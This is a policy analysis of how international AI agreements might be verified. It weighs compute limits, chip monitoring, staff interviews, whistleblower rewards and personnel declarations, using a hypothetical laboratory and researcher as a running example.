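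This is the closest these proposals come to a personnel declaration, but it would fall well short of a list of researchers. In banking, such checks mostly concern a business's owners and directors, so a cloud company might learn who runs Harbour Street without hearing of Lindqvist. The information would go to a national authority, which need not share it with other states. A laboratory that owns its chips, as Harbour Street does, has no cloud company to report on it.

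Scholefield and colleagues also propose that auditors assess each developer's safety culture, meaning how seriously its staff and managers take risks. They note that the IAEA does this at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff. AI auditors using the same methods would learn some researchers' names. But they would report on the organisation, and accredited private firms could carry out the audits, so the names might never reach a verifying body.

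### Why the drafters chose chips

Scholefield and colleagues explain the appeal of computing limits by quoting Girish Sastry and others, who call computation "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can detect a large data centre from its heavy electricity use and from satellite and infrared images. Chip makers and cloud companies can exclude a customer from large-scale training by refusing to serve it. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation the chips perform.

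An inspector at Harbour Street could work out from the number and type of chips how long the cluster would need to reach the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its 6,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ together, so they would need about 417,000 seconds, just under five days. If records then showed that the whole cluster had spent three weeks on one model, the laboratory would have broken the limit, no matter who had done the work.

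Inspectors can add up computing power, but they can't add up specialists' skills to work out what a group could build. Forty-five specialists might produce a breakthrough in a month or nothing in three years. States can't withhold researchers' knowledge as they can withhold chips, because researchers already have it. Declaring personnel could also expose individuals to threats, which reporting chips does not.

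Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A verifying body could plausibly monitor 30 organisations, but their staff would number in the thousands, and many of those people change jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues add that cloud companies already measure the size of training runs for business reasons, so governments would not need a new domestic monitoring system.

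The case for monitoring chips is weaker when inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Harbour Street could declare all 6,000 accurately but claim that they were serving customers when they were training a banned model. Scholefield and colleagues discuss chips that would report their own location or detect unauthorised use, but say that the technology needs more research and that states might have to replace or modify older hardware. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the computation used for a model's initial training or to include later improvements and the computation used to run it. Lindqvist could settle some of these questions in an interview by telling an inspector which model her team had trained and how.

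### The objection from better algorithms

A computing limit works as long as the amount of computation is a good guide to what an AI system can do. Better algorithms make it a less reliable guide, because a more efficient training method lets a developer build an equally capable system with fewer operations. In their November 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year.

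Suppose states ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP because they consider systems of that size too dangerous. If the compute needed to match a system trained at the limit falls to a third each year, a developer needs 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. After three years that is 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 4% of the limit.

Alternatively, a developer could stay just under the limit and build something more powerful. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the third year would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency, slightly above the level at which Bilge would have banned development outright.

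These figures depend heavily on the rate of progress. The table shows the results for twofold, threefold and fivefold annual improvement. The last column gives the number of chips Harbour Street would need in the third year to do in five days what its 6,000 chips could do in five days at the start.

| Annual improvement | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Chips needed in year 3 |
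|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 750 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 222 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²¹ | 48 |

The constant rate is an assumption, and progress could instead speed up as AI systems do more of the research, or slow down once researchers have found the easier improvements. Even in the twofold case, a fixed limit is badly out of date within three years.

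Article III of Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty recognises that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, and has states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, the limit could be up to three times too high by the time they met. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20%. Such frequent revision would be difficult in a treaty, though, because states would have to agree on each cut and developers would have reason to lobby against it. Article III contains no formula that would lower the limit automatically.

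The Moratorium Threshold stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP in the second version of the treaty. Between November 2023 and September 2025, a threefold annual improvement would have cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of nearly eight. Miotti would have had to lower the threshold to roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

Lowering the limit keeps the rule up to date but makes it harder to enforce. An inspector has a fair chance of finding 6,000 chips in one place. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same job would take 222 chips, and after six years about eight, which fit in a single server. Far more than 30 organisations own a server like that. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold based on computation "may become unviable" as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. They propose lowering the threshold over time, investing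 in safety research, and having an agency monitor whether developers follow the best safety practices.

A computing limit can still be useful. Without one, developers can use both better algorithms and more chips, and a cap removes the second source of growth. Hausenloy and colleagues also expected computation and data to remain highly relevant to what the most advanced models can do. A cap might therefore delay advances by several years, but it could not hold AI at a fixed level for decades while research continued.

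MIRI's draft agreement of late 2025 combined lower computing limits with limits on research. It would monitor training above 10²² FLOP, ban it above 10²⁴ and cover clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100 chips. A cluster of 15 H100s would fall just outside the rules and, at the speed assumed above, would need more than five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same cluster could produce an equally capable system in about ten weeks.

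States could close that gap by registering ever smaller clusters, or they could try to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Miotti and Wasil defined "algorithmic improvement" in Article I of their treaty but did not use the term in any of the obligations that follow. *Article VIII* of the September 2025 treaty draft restricts such work, including "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models". To enforce that rule, a verifying body would need to know what researchers like Lindqvist were working on, even if they used only a few chips.

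## Verification studies that treat staff as witnesses

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 propose interviews with AI staff and programmes for whistleblowers. States or companies would report their computing, and employees would help a verifying body judge whether those reports were true. For example, an inspector could ask Maria Lindqvist, who develops training methods at Harbour Street, what its 6,000 chips have been used for. None of the studies proposes that states declare their AI staff, but a verifying body could hardly organise the interviews described in the latest study without a list of employees.

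### Two surveys from 2024

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sorts them by how much cooperation each one needs. It lists whistleblowers among the "national technical means", an arms control term for methods, such as satellite surveillance, that a country can use without the other side's permission. A foreign government could in principle reward a laboratory's employee, contractor or neighbour for reporting something odd, even if the laboratory's own government objected. Interviews with key staff, by contrast, are part of inspections of AI developers, which need the host country's consent.

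In practice, whistleblowing may need the government's consent too. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting a verifying body. They propose that the body meet employees regularly in person, an idea they credit to Mauricio Baker, but it can do so only if the government lets it in.

Wasil and colleagues also note that a violator could avoid exposure by keeping its organisation small and secretive, or by doing the work in one that has not registered as an AI developer. Moving the work would defeat a staff list as well, because the unregistered employer would never have submitted one. Whistleblowers may also lack access to the important facts, fear retaliation or make things up, so Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors or intelligence services check their claims.

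In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which first appeared in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible. They think states could set up either in under a year, whereas most of the other methods in their catalogue need years of research first. Whistleblowers would be guaranteed asylum and have a reporting channel that works even under intense state surveillance. Interviews would take place in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

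Scher and Thiergart's best argument for witnesses is their flexibility. A sensor on a chip can support only a narrow claim, such as how much power the chip drew, whereas an employee can say whether a developer is keeping a loosely worded safety promise. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", citing their long use in other fields, but do not estimate how often a witness would come forward. In MIRI's short summary of the catalogue, from March 2026, whistleblower programmes provide "additional verification" and interviews appear only in a footnote.

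### Six layers of verification

Baker and four co-authors go into much more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that the American research institute RAND published in July 2025. They consider rules for AI development and deployment involving thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A "Prover", usually a state, tries to show a "Verifier" that it is complying. Organisations on the Prover's side would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for.

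They chose to account for chips, as the drafters of the computing limits did, after comparing them with data, electricity, "human capital" and other things AI developers need. They rate frontier researchers as less specialised than chips, since researchers also do other things with their time and many other people could learn their skills. Accounting for researchers would therefore intrude more on unrelated activities. They also rate the physical footprint of researchers as medium and that of chips as relatively large.

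The Verifier has to establish four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters are hidden. Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of methods that could, if fully developed, establish all four on its own. They identify six layers, three of which rely on people.

| Layer | How it produces evidence | Main weakness |
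|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and states might have to replace millions of chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Results are imprecise, and some of the methods don't exist yet |
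| Whistleblower programmes | Employees deliberately report violations | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees reveal violations by accident, for example by contradicting one another | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | It is more adversarial, and other countries can't easily check the findings |

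To reach these judgments, the team reviewed the literature, imagined how a highly motivated major government would cheat each method, revised the design and tried to cheat it again. They also interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions or to answer technical questions. The sample questions for specialists all concern chips and data centres, such as how precisely one can infer a chip's workload from physical measurements. The interviews therefore test the hardware proposals better than the assumptions about how frightened employees behave.

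Baker and colleagues conclude that the three personnel layers are the most ready of the six. These layers need no new technology and could provide some assurance at short notice, while governments could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the personnel layers would be, because a government could confine a violation to a few carefully vetted people and watch them closely.

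How much this matters depends on the number of people involved. The paper counts the contributors whom developers named for three prominent models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as the people who built the data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a violation and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders reports it is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 94% for 287 people, 36% for the 45 specialists at Harbour Street and 11% for a team of 12. If the government picks unusually loyal people and cuts the individual chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone reports the violation falls to 25% even with 287 people.

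For the same reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that witnesses would reliably expose small-scale deployments, which require few people. Witnesses would also be of limited help if better algorithms let developers train banned models within computing limits. If a developer can eventually train such a model on a single server, perhaps only three people will know about it.

Witnesses can, however, make the technical layers harder to defeat. One expert with experience in hardware manufacturing told the team that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and engineers test the chips for anomalies. A state that wanted to plant a flaw in its chips would therefore create new potential whistleblowers.

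The number of human witnesses could fall as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers, maintenance staff and those who oversee deployed systems. They also suggest that states require developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could have this behaviour removed, but the person who removed it could reveal that they had done so.

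### How an interview would work

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, state representatives sit in on interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues would instead let employees talk to the Verifier in private. The employer would have to send relevant staff at regular intervals to a building that the Verifier physically secures, perhaps an office near the laboratory. Encrypted messages would not be enough, because they don't protect someone whose government is filming her or has tampered with her computer. Because the visits would be routine and compulsory, attending one would not identify an employee as an informer. Every visit could last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer than her colleagues.

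Inspectors could ask an employee for information that should match the declaration, such as which model her team trained in March. They could instead ask her to check the declaration herself, but that is harder to arrange because the declaration may contain trade secrets that the inspectors have no right to see.

The paper's low-tech solution is an ordinary personal computer. Harbour Street loads it with the relevant parts of its declaration, such as its training code and a record of how it divided its chips between projects. The inspectors may take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. By comparing hashes, they can confirm that Lindqvist is reading the same declaration that Harbour Street submitted elsewhere. A representative of each side supervises her, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard, so her employer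 can't tell what she looks at or types. The arrangement assures the laboratory that the inspectors aren't reading its code and the inspectors that she really is reviewing it.

Suppose the declaration says that all 6,000 chips served customers throughout March. Lindqvist spent three weeks of that month training a new model on them, so she can tell the inspectors that the entry is false, even if she had not known that her employer was breaking a rule. A colleague who worked on something else might notice nothing, so the Verifier needs to meet people in different jobs. Researchers and engineers could recognise a false account of a training run, and the staff who manage a cluster could notice undeclared work on it. Builders, suppliers and finance staff might know about an entire data centre that the state had not declared.

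Some employees will intend to lie in their interviews. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies in their answers, but employees who expect an interview can rehearse. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might get all its accomplices to lie successfully by keeping them loyal and telling each of them little. If the evidence is ambiguous, the Verifier could interview a larger random sample and let more employees examine the declarations. As a last resort, its own inspectors could read the code.

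The most awkward moment for Lindqvist may come after the interview. The two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, and her employer, Harbour Street, could ask its staff afterwards whether anyone had pressed them for secrets. This is a reasonable defence against espionage, but it also gives Harbour Street an excuse to question Lindqvist as soon as she gets back. A manager who is allowed to ask what the inspectors wanted to know can easily go on to ask what she told them.

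### Whom to invite and who holds the list

If the organisation being inspected decides who counts as a relevant employee, it can hold back someone who might reveal a violation and send someone it trusts more. Baker and colleagues propose several checks against this. The Verifier could look up the publications and social media accounts of each person sent, and test whether they have the knowledge that the job requires. It could also check whether "the claimed number of employees" is roughly normal for the role.

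These checks imply a personnel declaration, although the paper's formal declarations cover only computing. The Verifier can't assess a claimed number of staff unless the employer supplies an aggregate headcount by role. It needs a visitor's name to look up their publications, and somebody needs a list of potential interviewees to draw a random sample. Baker and colleagues leave open who would hold that list.

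If the employer holds the list, the original problem remains. Giving it to the Verifier solves that problem but increases the risk of espionage. In an agreement between the United States and China, the Verifier might be the rival government, and national intelligence is one of the six layers.

A compromise could use the paper's hashing technique. Harbour Street would list its 45 specialists, add a random number to each entry so that nobody could guess the names, and give the Verifier a hash of each entry. The Verifier would pick three hashes. Harbour Street would reveal those three entries and send those three people, and the Verifier could check the entries against their hashes. The Verifier would learn three names and a headcount. Harbour Street could not swap Lindqvist for a colleague after the draw, though it could have left her off the list at the start.

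Baker and colleagues suggest that the people who do attend could report omissions. An engineer who sits next to Lindqvist would know that her name was missing, and might also notice an impostor. This could work well for one missing person in an otherwise honest team, but it would work badly if the laboratory had kept a whole secret team off the list, in a building that the other employees never entered.

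Most of the model developers' teams number in the hundreds, but two suppliers the paper mentions, the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business AWS, have around 100,000 employees each. Interviewing them all would be impractical, so Baker and colleagues would mainly invite the most relevant staff and accept that they might miss someone.

Where the boundary is drawn can greatly change inspectors' chances of interviewing someone who knows about a violation, as a rough calculation shows. If 50 people at a company of 100,000 know about a secret order of chips, and inspectors interview 1,000 employees at random, they have about a 40% chance of reaching at least one of the 50. If they can narrow the pool to 5,000 people in relevant jobs, and all 50 are among them, the same 1,000 interviews are almost certain to include one. But inspectors can only narrow the pool if they know who does which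 job, and a careful violator would try to use people whose job titles fall outside it. Inspectors may also learn nothing from an accomplice they interview.

The Verifier could compile its own list of some specialists without asking any state to declare them. A state that wanted to defeat the chips' security at the hardware level would probably need hardware security researchers, who form a small community. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. The Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and offer each a chance to report violations. Academics should be easier to identify and approach than engineers at a secretive laboratory, because they publish under their own names.

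### Paying people to report violations

Employees who know about a violation still need a reason to take the risk of reporting it. Baker and colleagues suggest training, changes to hiring practices, asylum, financial rewards, and public statements by political and industry leaders that whistleblowing is legitimate. Wasil and colleagues add legal support, job protection, and cooperation between countries to protect whistleblowers across borders.

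Both studies point to the financial rewards offered by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. Congress created the scheme in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people qualify if they voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three whistleblowers who shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing its customers' cash.

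SEC whistleblower payments vary widely from year to year. In fiscal year 2023 the SEC awarded nearly $600 million, more than half of it in two awards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023). One person received $279 million for information about fraud at the Swedish company Ericsson. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people.

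Baker and colleagues write that whistleblowing contributed to about $2 billion or more in SEC fines in 2023. They appear to have inferred this from the $600 million in awards, which is 30% of $2 billion. This estimate probably assigns some fines to the wrong year. Merrill Lynch, for example, settled in 2016, but its whistleblowers received their award in 2018.

A scheme that offers large rewards also attracts worthless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme over frivolous claims. Baker and colleagues would discourage false accusations by paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation, but the verifying body would still have to read every report.

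The American scheme would be hard to copy in an AI agreement because the money comes from offenders. One whistleblower in 2025, whose information saved SEC staff significant time, received nothing because the regulator had not collected any money when it made its decision. A government that secretly broke an AI agreement might never pay a fine, so the other parties would need to finance rewards in advance. Unlike an American banker, Lindqvist could hardly expect her country's courts to protect her if she reported a project run by her own government. A reward would also be of little use if she couldn't leave the country, so asylum might matter more to her than money.

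Two features of the scheme look more useful. First, it pays people who took part in the wrongdoing, though it may reduce their awards. It reduced awards in four cases in 2025 because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The best witnesses to a secret AI project would probably be working on it, and they would need to know that they could still come forward. Second, the scheme is open to foreigners, and China was among the five countries outside the United States from which the most tips came in 2025.

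### Risks of abuse

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing, use technology that keeps data confidential, and have several parties approve any enforcement action. In interviews, employees could disclose only very small amounts of information, and could not transfer models, data or code except through secure systems. Countries that distrust each other might set up national verification offices that hire citizens of third countries as interviewers.

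Baker and colleagues' firmest restriction is their recommendation against trying to develop a dependable lie detector, which they also leave out of their list of research priorities. Their reason is its potential for abuse. A government that acquired one to question AI researchers could also use it on journalists and political opponents. No such device exists, and although one would remove the main weakness of interviews, without it they may remain unreliable.

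Many of the safeguards protect the employer's code and the state's secrets. Those that protect employees, such as the hidden screen and the visits of equal length, mainly cover what happens in the interview building. They don't specify who may see the staff records behind the interviews, how long anyone may keep them, or whether an intelligence agency may have a copy. If Lindqvist's government learned that the inspectors had asked to see her a second time, it might suspect her no matter how well they had concealed what she said.

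## The Oxford report's doubts about controls on personnel

Interviews and whistleblower programmes work only if people who know about a violation can reach the verifying body and want to talk. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that an agreement could ensure this when the stakes are high. They call monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible" and would verify rules on AI mainly through hardware. Their objections are good reasons not to rely on a personnel declaration alone, but most of them aren't reasons to leave it out.

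The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the report in July 2025. Its 27 authors do not all endorse every claim, and one of them, Scher, suggested a year later that high-risk researchers declare themselves. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which treaties may have to regulate even the secret AI work of militaries and intelligence agencies, and governments have far more to hide than companies selling chatbots.

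### What a state would have to prove

Harack and colleagues define a verifiable personnel control as one that lets a state show that it manages its staff as the agreement requires and that no other staff are present. The controls could include background checks, a ban on second jobs, limits on travel and contacts, rules about electronic devices, and laws against sharing secrets. Governments have used many of these before. The Manhattan Project, for example, restricted where its scientists could go and whom they could meet.

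The difficulty is proving that a state is not secretly influencing staff. Suppose an agreement forbids Maria Lindqvist, who develops training methods at Harbour Street, to take a second job. Her government can show inspectors her contract and the relevant law, but it can hardly show that no official has told her to ignore both. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could describe its management rules in detail while secretly influencing staff through loyalty tests and threats. Some ways of ruling this out would limit personal liberty in ways that liberal countries would find hard to accept.

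The Oxford report also considers using AI systems to monitor key staff. Such a system might be able to determine whether the people it monitored were complying, but somebody would still have to prove that nobody else could commit the violation. The system would also hold a record of everything those people did, making it an extremely valuable target for spies.

Other claims would rest on access to personnel, through interviews or regular opportunities to report violations. In the most discreet version, each employee who visited a neutral site would transmit a single yes or no, and the verifying body would see only the pooled results. This would reveal little about the state's other secrets. But the state could hide the violation from everyone in the group, choose loyal people as its members or threaten members' families. Secure records of which employee saw which information, and when, might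 make it harder to hide the violation, but would not prevent threats.

Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in military or secret government projects. They refer readers to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, for a detailed treatment.

The Oxford report's precedent for interviews is poorly supported. The report states that the IAEA can interview declared nuclear personnel during safeguards inspections, but it cites a standard on how regulatory bodies oversee safety. The Additional Protocol contains no such right.

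### Five hundred accurate names

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is harder. According to Harack and colleagues, the same is true of people. A state may be able to explain convincingly what a declared team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists.

Suppose Harbour Street's country declares 500 people who develop frontier AI, including Lindqvist and her 44 fellow specialists. Inspectors choose 50 names at random and visit each person at work. If 25 of the 500 entries were false, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one. The inspectors find no errors, so they check the other 450 names, and those are accurate too.

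They now know that 500 real people hold the jobs the state described. But they have learned nothing about a team of 12 in a rented office across town, because a sample drawn from the list can't include anyone missing from it. They also don't know what Lindqvist does on her own computer in the evening.

The inspectors need names from another source to check the list for omissions. Suppose they collect 200 from recent papers and conference programmes and find 160 of them on the list. If those 200 are typical of the field, the 500 names on the list cover 80% of it, and the country has about 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625 such researchers. The inspectors can ask about the 40 missing researchers, some of whom may have changed careers. But a secret team would not publish, so even if all 200 names were on the list, the inspectors could conclude only that the state had declared the researchers who publish.

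Inspectors could also compare the list with the total supply of capable researchers. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a finite resource inspectors can account for, the less remains for secret use. They apply this mainly to chips, but add that money and skilled workers committed to known chip factories are not available for secret ones. A verified list of 500 researchers would leave 100 unaccounted for if the country had 600, but 4,500 if it had 5,000. Some drafters of the 2025 treaties think the top researchers are few enough to track, but even 100 would be enough to staff eight teams of 12.

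The supply of people is also harder to estimate than the supply of chips. A factory's sales records show roughly how many chips exist, but nobody keeps a comparable record of who could learn to train a frontier model. A state can train new researchers after submitting its list.

### The security cost of staff data

Verification often requires information that a state would rather keep from its rivals. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. Information about AI staff could pose a similar problem, because where someone lives or works may be a security matter if that person has an important role.

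The harm a declaration does to the state making it depends on how sensitive and specific it is, and on what the other side already knows. A state loses nothing by declaring information that foreign intelligence services already have. Lindqvist has published papers under her own name and her employer's, so a rival would learn very little from an entry giving only those two names. It would learn much more from an entry with her address and current project, or from the name of a military laboratory engineer who has never published anything.

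The security objection therefore applies most strongly to a detailed list of names. A total headcount exposes no individual, although figures for each site could still show a rival where a secret programme was growing. Security concerns also make a list more likely to be incomplete, because a state has the strongest reason to leave out the people inspectors most want to find. An agreement could exempt military laboratories to make a list acceptable, but if Lindqvist then moved to an exempt laboratory, inspectors would see only that she had left the list.

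Delaying disclosure could reduce the harm it does. Harack and colleagues describe a "cryptographic escrow" for facilities, in which a state would hand over only hashes at first and reveal the entries later. The delay would shrink as the parties gained confidence. A hashed staff list like the one in the previous section could work the same way. But inspectors might not discover a false entry for years, and by then the person might have retired.

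Chips could perhaps be monitored without revealing their location. Both sides would inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container, and its owner would then move it to a secret place. Sensors would keep reporting whether anyone had tampered with it. Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative. This method has no equivalent for researchers, who move around and learn things unrelated to the agreement.

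### Why they prefer hardware

Harack and colleagues give most weight to the difference between accounting for chips and accounting for knowledge. They consider it extremely difficult to identify everyone who might know a particular fact, as a verifying body would have to do to control knowledge. They think a complete account of cutting-edge AI chips would be comparatively easy. Unlike researchers, these chips pass through bottlenecks. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture.

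Hardware can also disclose less than a human inspector. Harack (2026), the lead author, argues in *AI Verification* that all parties can inspect verification code and confirm that it will not remember or transmit anything unnecessary, a guarantee nobody can give about a person.

Harack and colleagues also argue that oversight of personnel does not scale as well as oversight by hardware. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to follow what thousands of researchers do every day, but it is a less persuasive objection to a list. A state could update 500 names, or even 5,000, once a year with ordinary office software. What the report calls infeasible is monitoring people, which requires far more than declaring them.

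The asymmetry also applies to hardware. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a state can let inspectors examine one computer system while running a secret one elsewhere. Inspectors can't examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The proposed system also needs a neutral data centre that both sides trust, and in 2025 Harack and colleagues were not sure that anyone could build one. They estimated that a crash programme covering a few important data centres would take about a year, and a more robust system up to three. In his 2026 article, Harack writes that existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but that he would not trust it with state secrets if the United States or China tried to break it.

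The case for hardware controls therefore depends partly on technology that does not yet exist in the necessary form. That risk is still reasonable to take for rules about large training runs, because those runs need many chips.

### Inspectors and assessors

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about people who work for the verifying body. They cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Its inspectors visited highly sensitive military sites under rules both governments had negotiated in detail. A data centre should be easier to inspect, because an inspector walking through it sees little beyond the layout, equipment and cables she came to check.

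The main limit is that there are too many chips for inspectors to examine repeatedly. By one estimate the report cites, Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check a data centre thoroughly once, then return for repairs, random visits and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits at another party's request. They warn that a state could abuse a challenge inspection to get into a site for unrelated reasons.

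Harack and colleagues use the word "assessor" for someone who examines sensitive material, such as training code, and judges whether it complies. An assessor might notice something that an automated test had missed, but would also remember the material. They suggest that she work inside a secure building and report only one bit for each judgement. Afterwards, she might have to stay out of government and leading AI companies for several years. In an extreme case, she might live and work for years in an isolated place that the inspected state had checked. They think this would be unworkable in most situations, but might be acceptable if it saved an important agreement.

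The report's strictest personnel controls apply to the verifying body's own staff. Such controls are more plausible for these assessors than for a country's AI researchers because the assessors, unlike the researchers, would be few, known by name and confined to a building that both sides could watch.

### What a declaration could still contribute

The asymmetry shows that a list can't prove its own completeness, but the list can still be useful. Harack and colleagues recommend building agreements around declarations because inspectors then only have to find a discrepancy. If inspectors discover 12 researchers in a rented office and the state has never declared anyone, they may have found only a small company. But if the state has submitted 500 names as a complete list and those researchers aren't on it, the same discovery is evidence of a violation.

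The loyalty tests and threats are also more an objection to trusting what employees say than to knowing who they are. The harm to security is the only objection that counts directly against a named list, because it occurs as soon as a state submits the names, whatever other verification exists. Less detail or a delay could reduce that harm.

Harack and colleagues say that personnel measures are poorly suited to be a "load-bearing" part of an agreement. But they expect that states could set up such measures comparatively quickly, and think the measures could be politically useful alone or alongside other methods. To show how a second method helps, they give the example of a state with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the state's chance of evading both is 1%.

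A staff list and a chip register would not be fully independent checks, since a state that hid a whole laboratory would hide its researchers and chips together. In the worst case, every deception that got past the better check would also get past the weaker one, and the chance of evading both would stay at 5%. The list would add more if the state declared the laboratory but gave false computing records, because inspectors would know whom to ask about them.

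Several of the agreements in the report would need personnel controls anyway. A state that received an advanced model, or sent its engineers abroad for training, would have to show that its people were protecting the model or knowledge. Harack and colleagues concede that such a state could hardly prove its controls were sufficient. They still rate these agreements as verifiable today, provided the state sharing the model or knowledge can tolerate the risk of misuse.

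Even the Oxford report's hardware proposals depend on controlling who can enter a data centre, because a person could carry in a hidden transmitter. Inspectors could watch the doors to check that a list of those people is complete. They could do something similar if all research of a certain kind took place in a few buildings, which the report mentions as a way to verify that a state is sharing all its results. The list would still miss anyone who did the research elsewhere.

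That gap matters most for an agreement that restricts research itself. Harack and colleagues say that governing algorithms would require personnel controls, which brings back all the difficulties they hoped to avoid by concentrating on chips. Inspectors might find a forbidden training method in the code that a data centre runs, but they would miss one that Lindqvist had worked out at home until someone used it on hardware they could see.

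## The 2025 drafts to halt superintelligence

Two related texts, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from September 2025 and the agreement that Scher and colleagues published that November, would forbid research into more powerful training methods wherever it takes place, so they have to deal with researchers directly. Both would let a verifying body interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in their workplaces. Neither would require a state to submit a list of its researchers or even count them, although the monitoring could hardly work without a list.

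### From an international agency to two governments

The two drafts share much of their wording but assign verification to different bodies. The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would oversee the agency and make most decisions by majority vote. In the November draft, the council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every new decision. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification, but the two governments would do much of it themselves, using their own intelligence services.

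Scher and colleagues think the United States and China would insist on checking each other independently. The September draft had already mentioned a two-country arrangement as an alternative to a central agency, which requires more trust.

Article IX, paragraph 2, applies this change to researchers. In both versions, the paragraph covers people who have worked on restricted research in the past and people who now work in "adjacent areas".

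| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | The agency interviews researchers | The United States and China interview researchers; the researcher's home state may oversee the interview |
| Monitoring | "Employment status and whereabouts" | "Employment status" |
| Embedded auditors | From the agency | From the United States and China |
| Help from states | All parties assist | All parties assist, the United States and China in particular |
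| Who receives the reports | The 15-member council | The council, initially the United States and China |

In the September version, an international official would question Maria Lindqvist, the specialist in training methods at Harbour Street. In the November version, American and Chinese officials would question her, though the text doesn't specify whether they would do so together. If Harbour Street were in Canada, the Canadian government would be letting two foreign powers interview its researchers without gaining a right to interview theirs. If it were in the United States, only the Chinese interview would matter much, since American officials questioning an American researcher would do little to reassure China.

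The stated purpose of home-state oversight is to prevent misconduct, and a foreign intelligence officer might well try to recruit or frighten Lindqvist. But she could hardly reveal a secret government project with her own government watching, and interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the same problem.

Both commentaries cite the nuclear Additional Protocol as a precedent for interviews, but it contains no right to conduct them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which both drafts borrow their challenge inspections, does contain an explicit right to conduct interviews, but neither draft cites that right.

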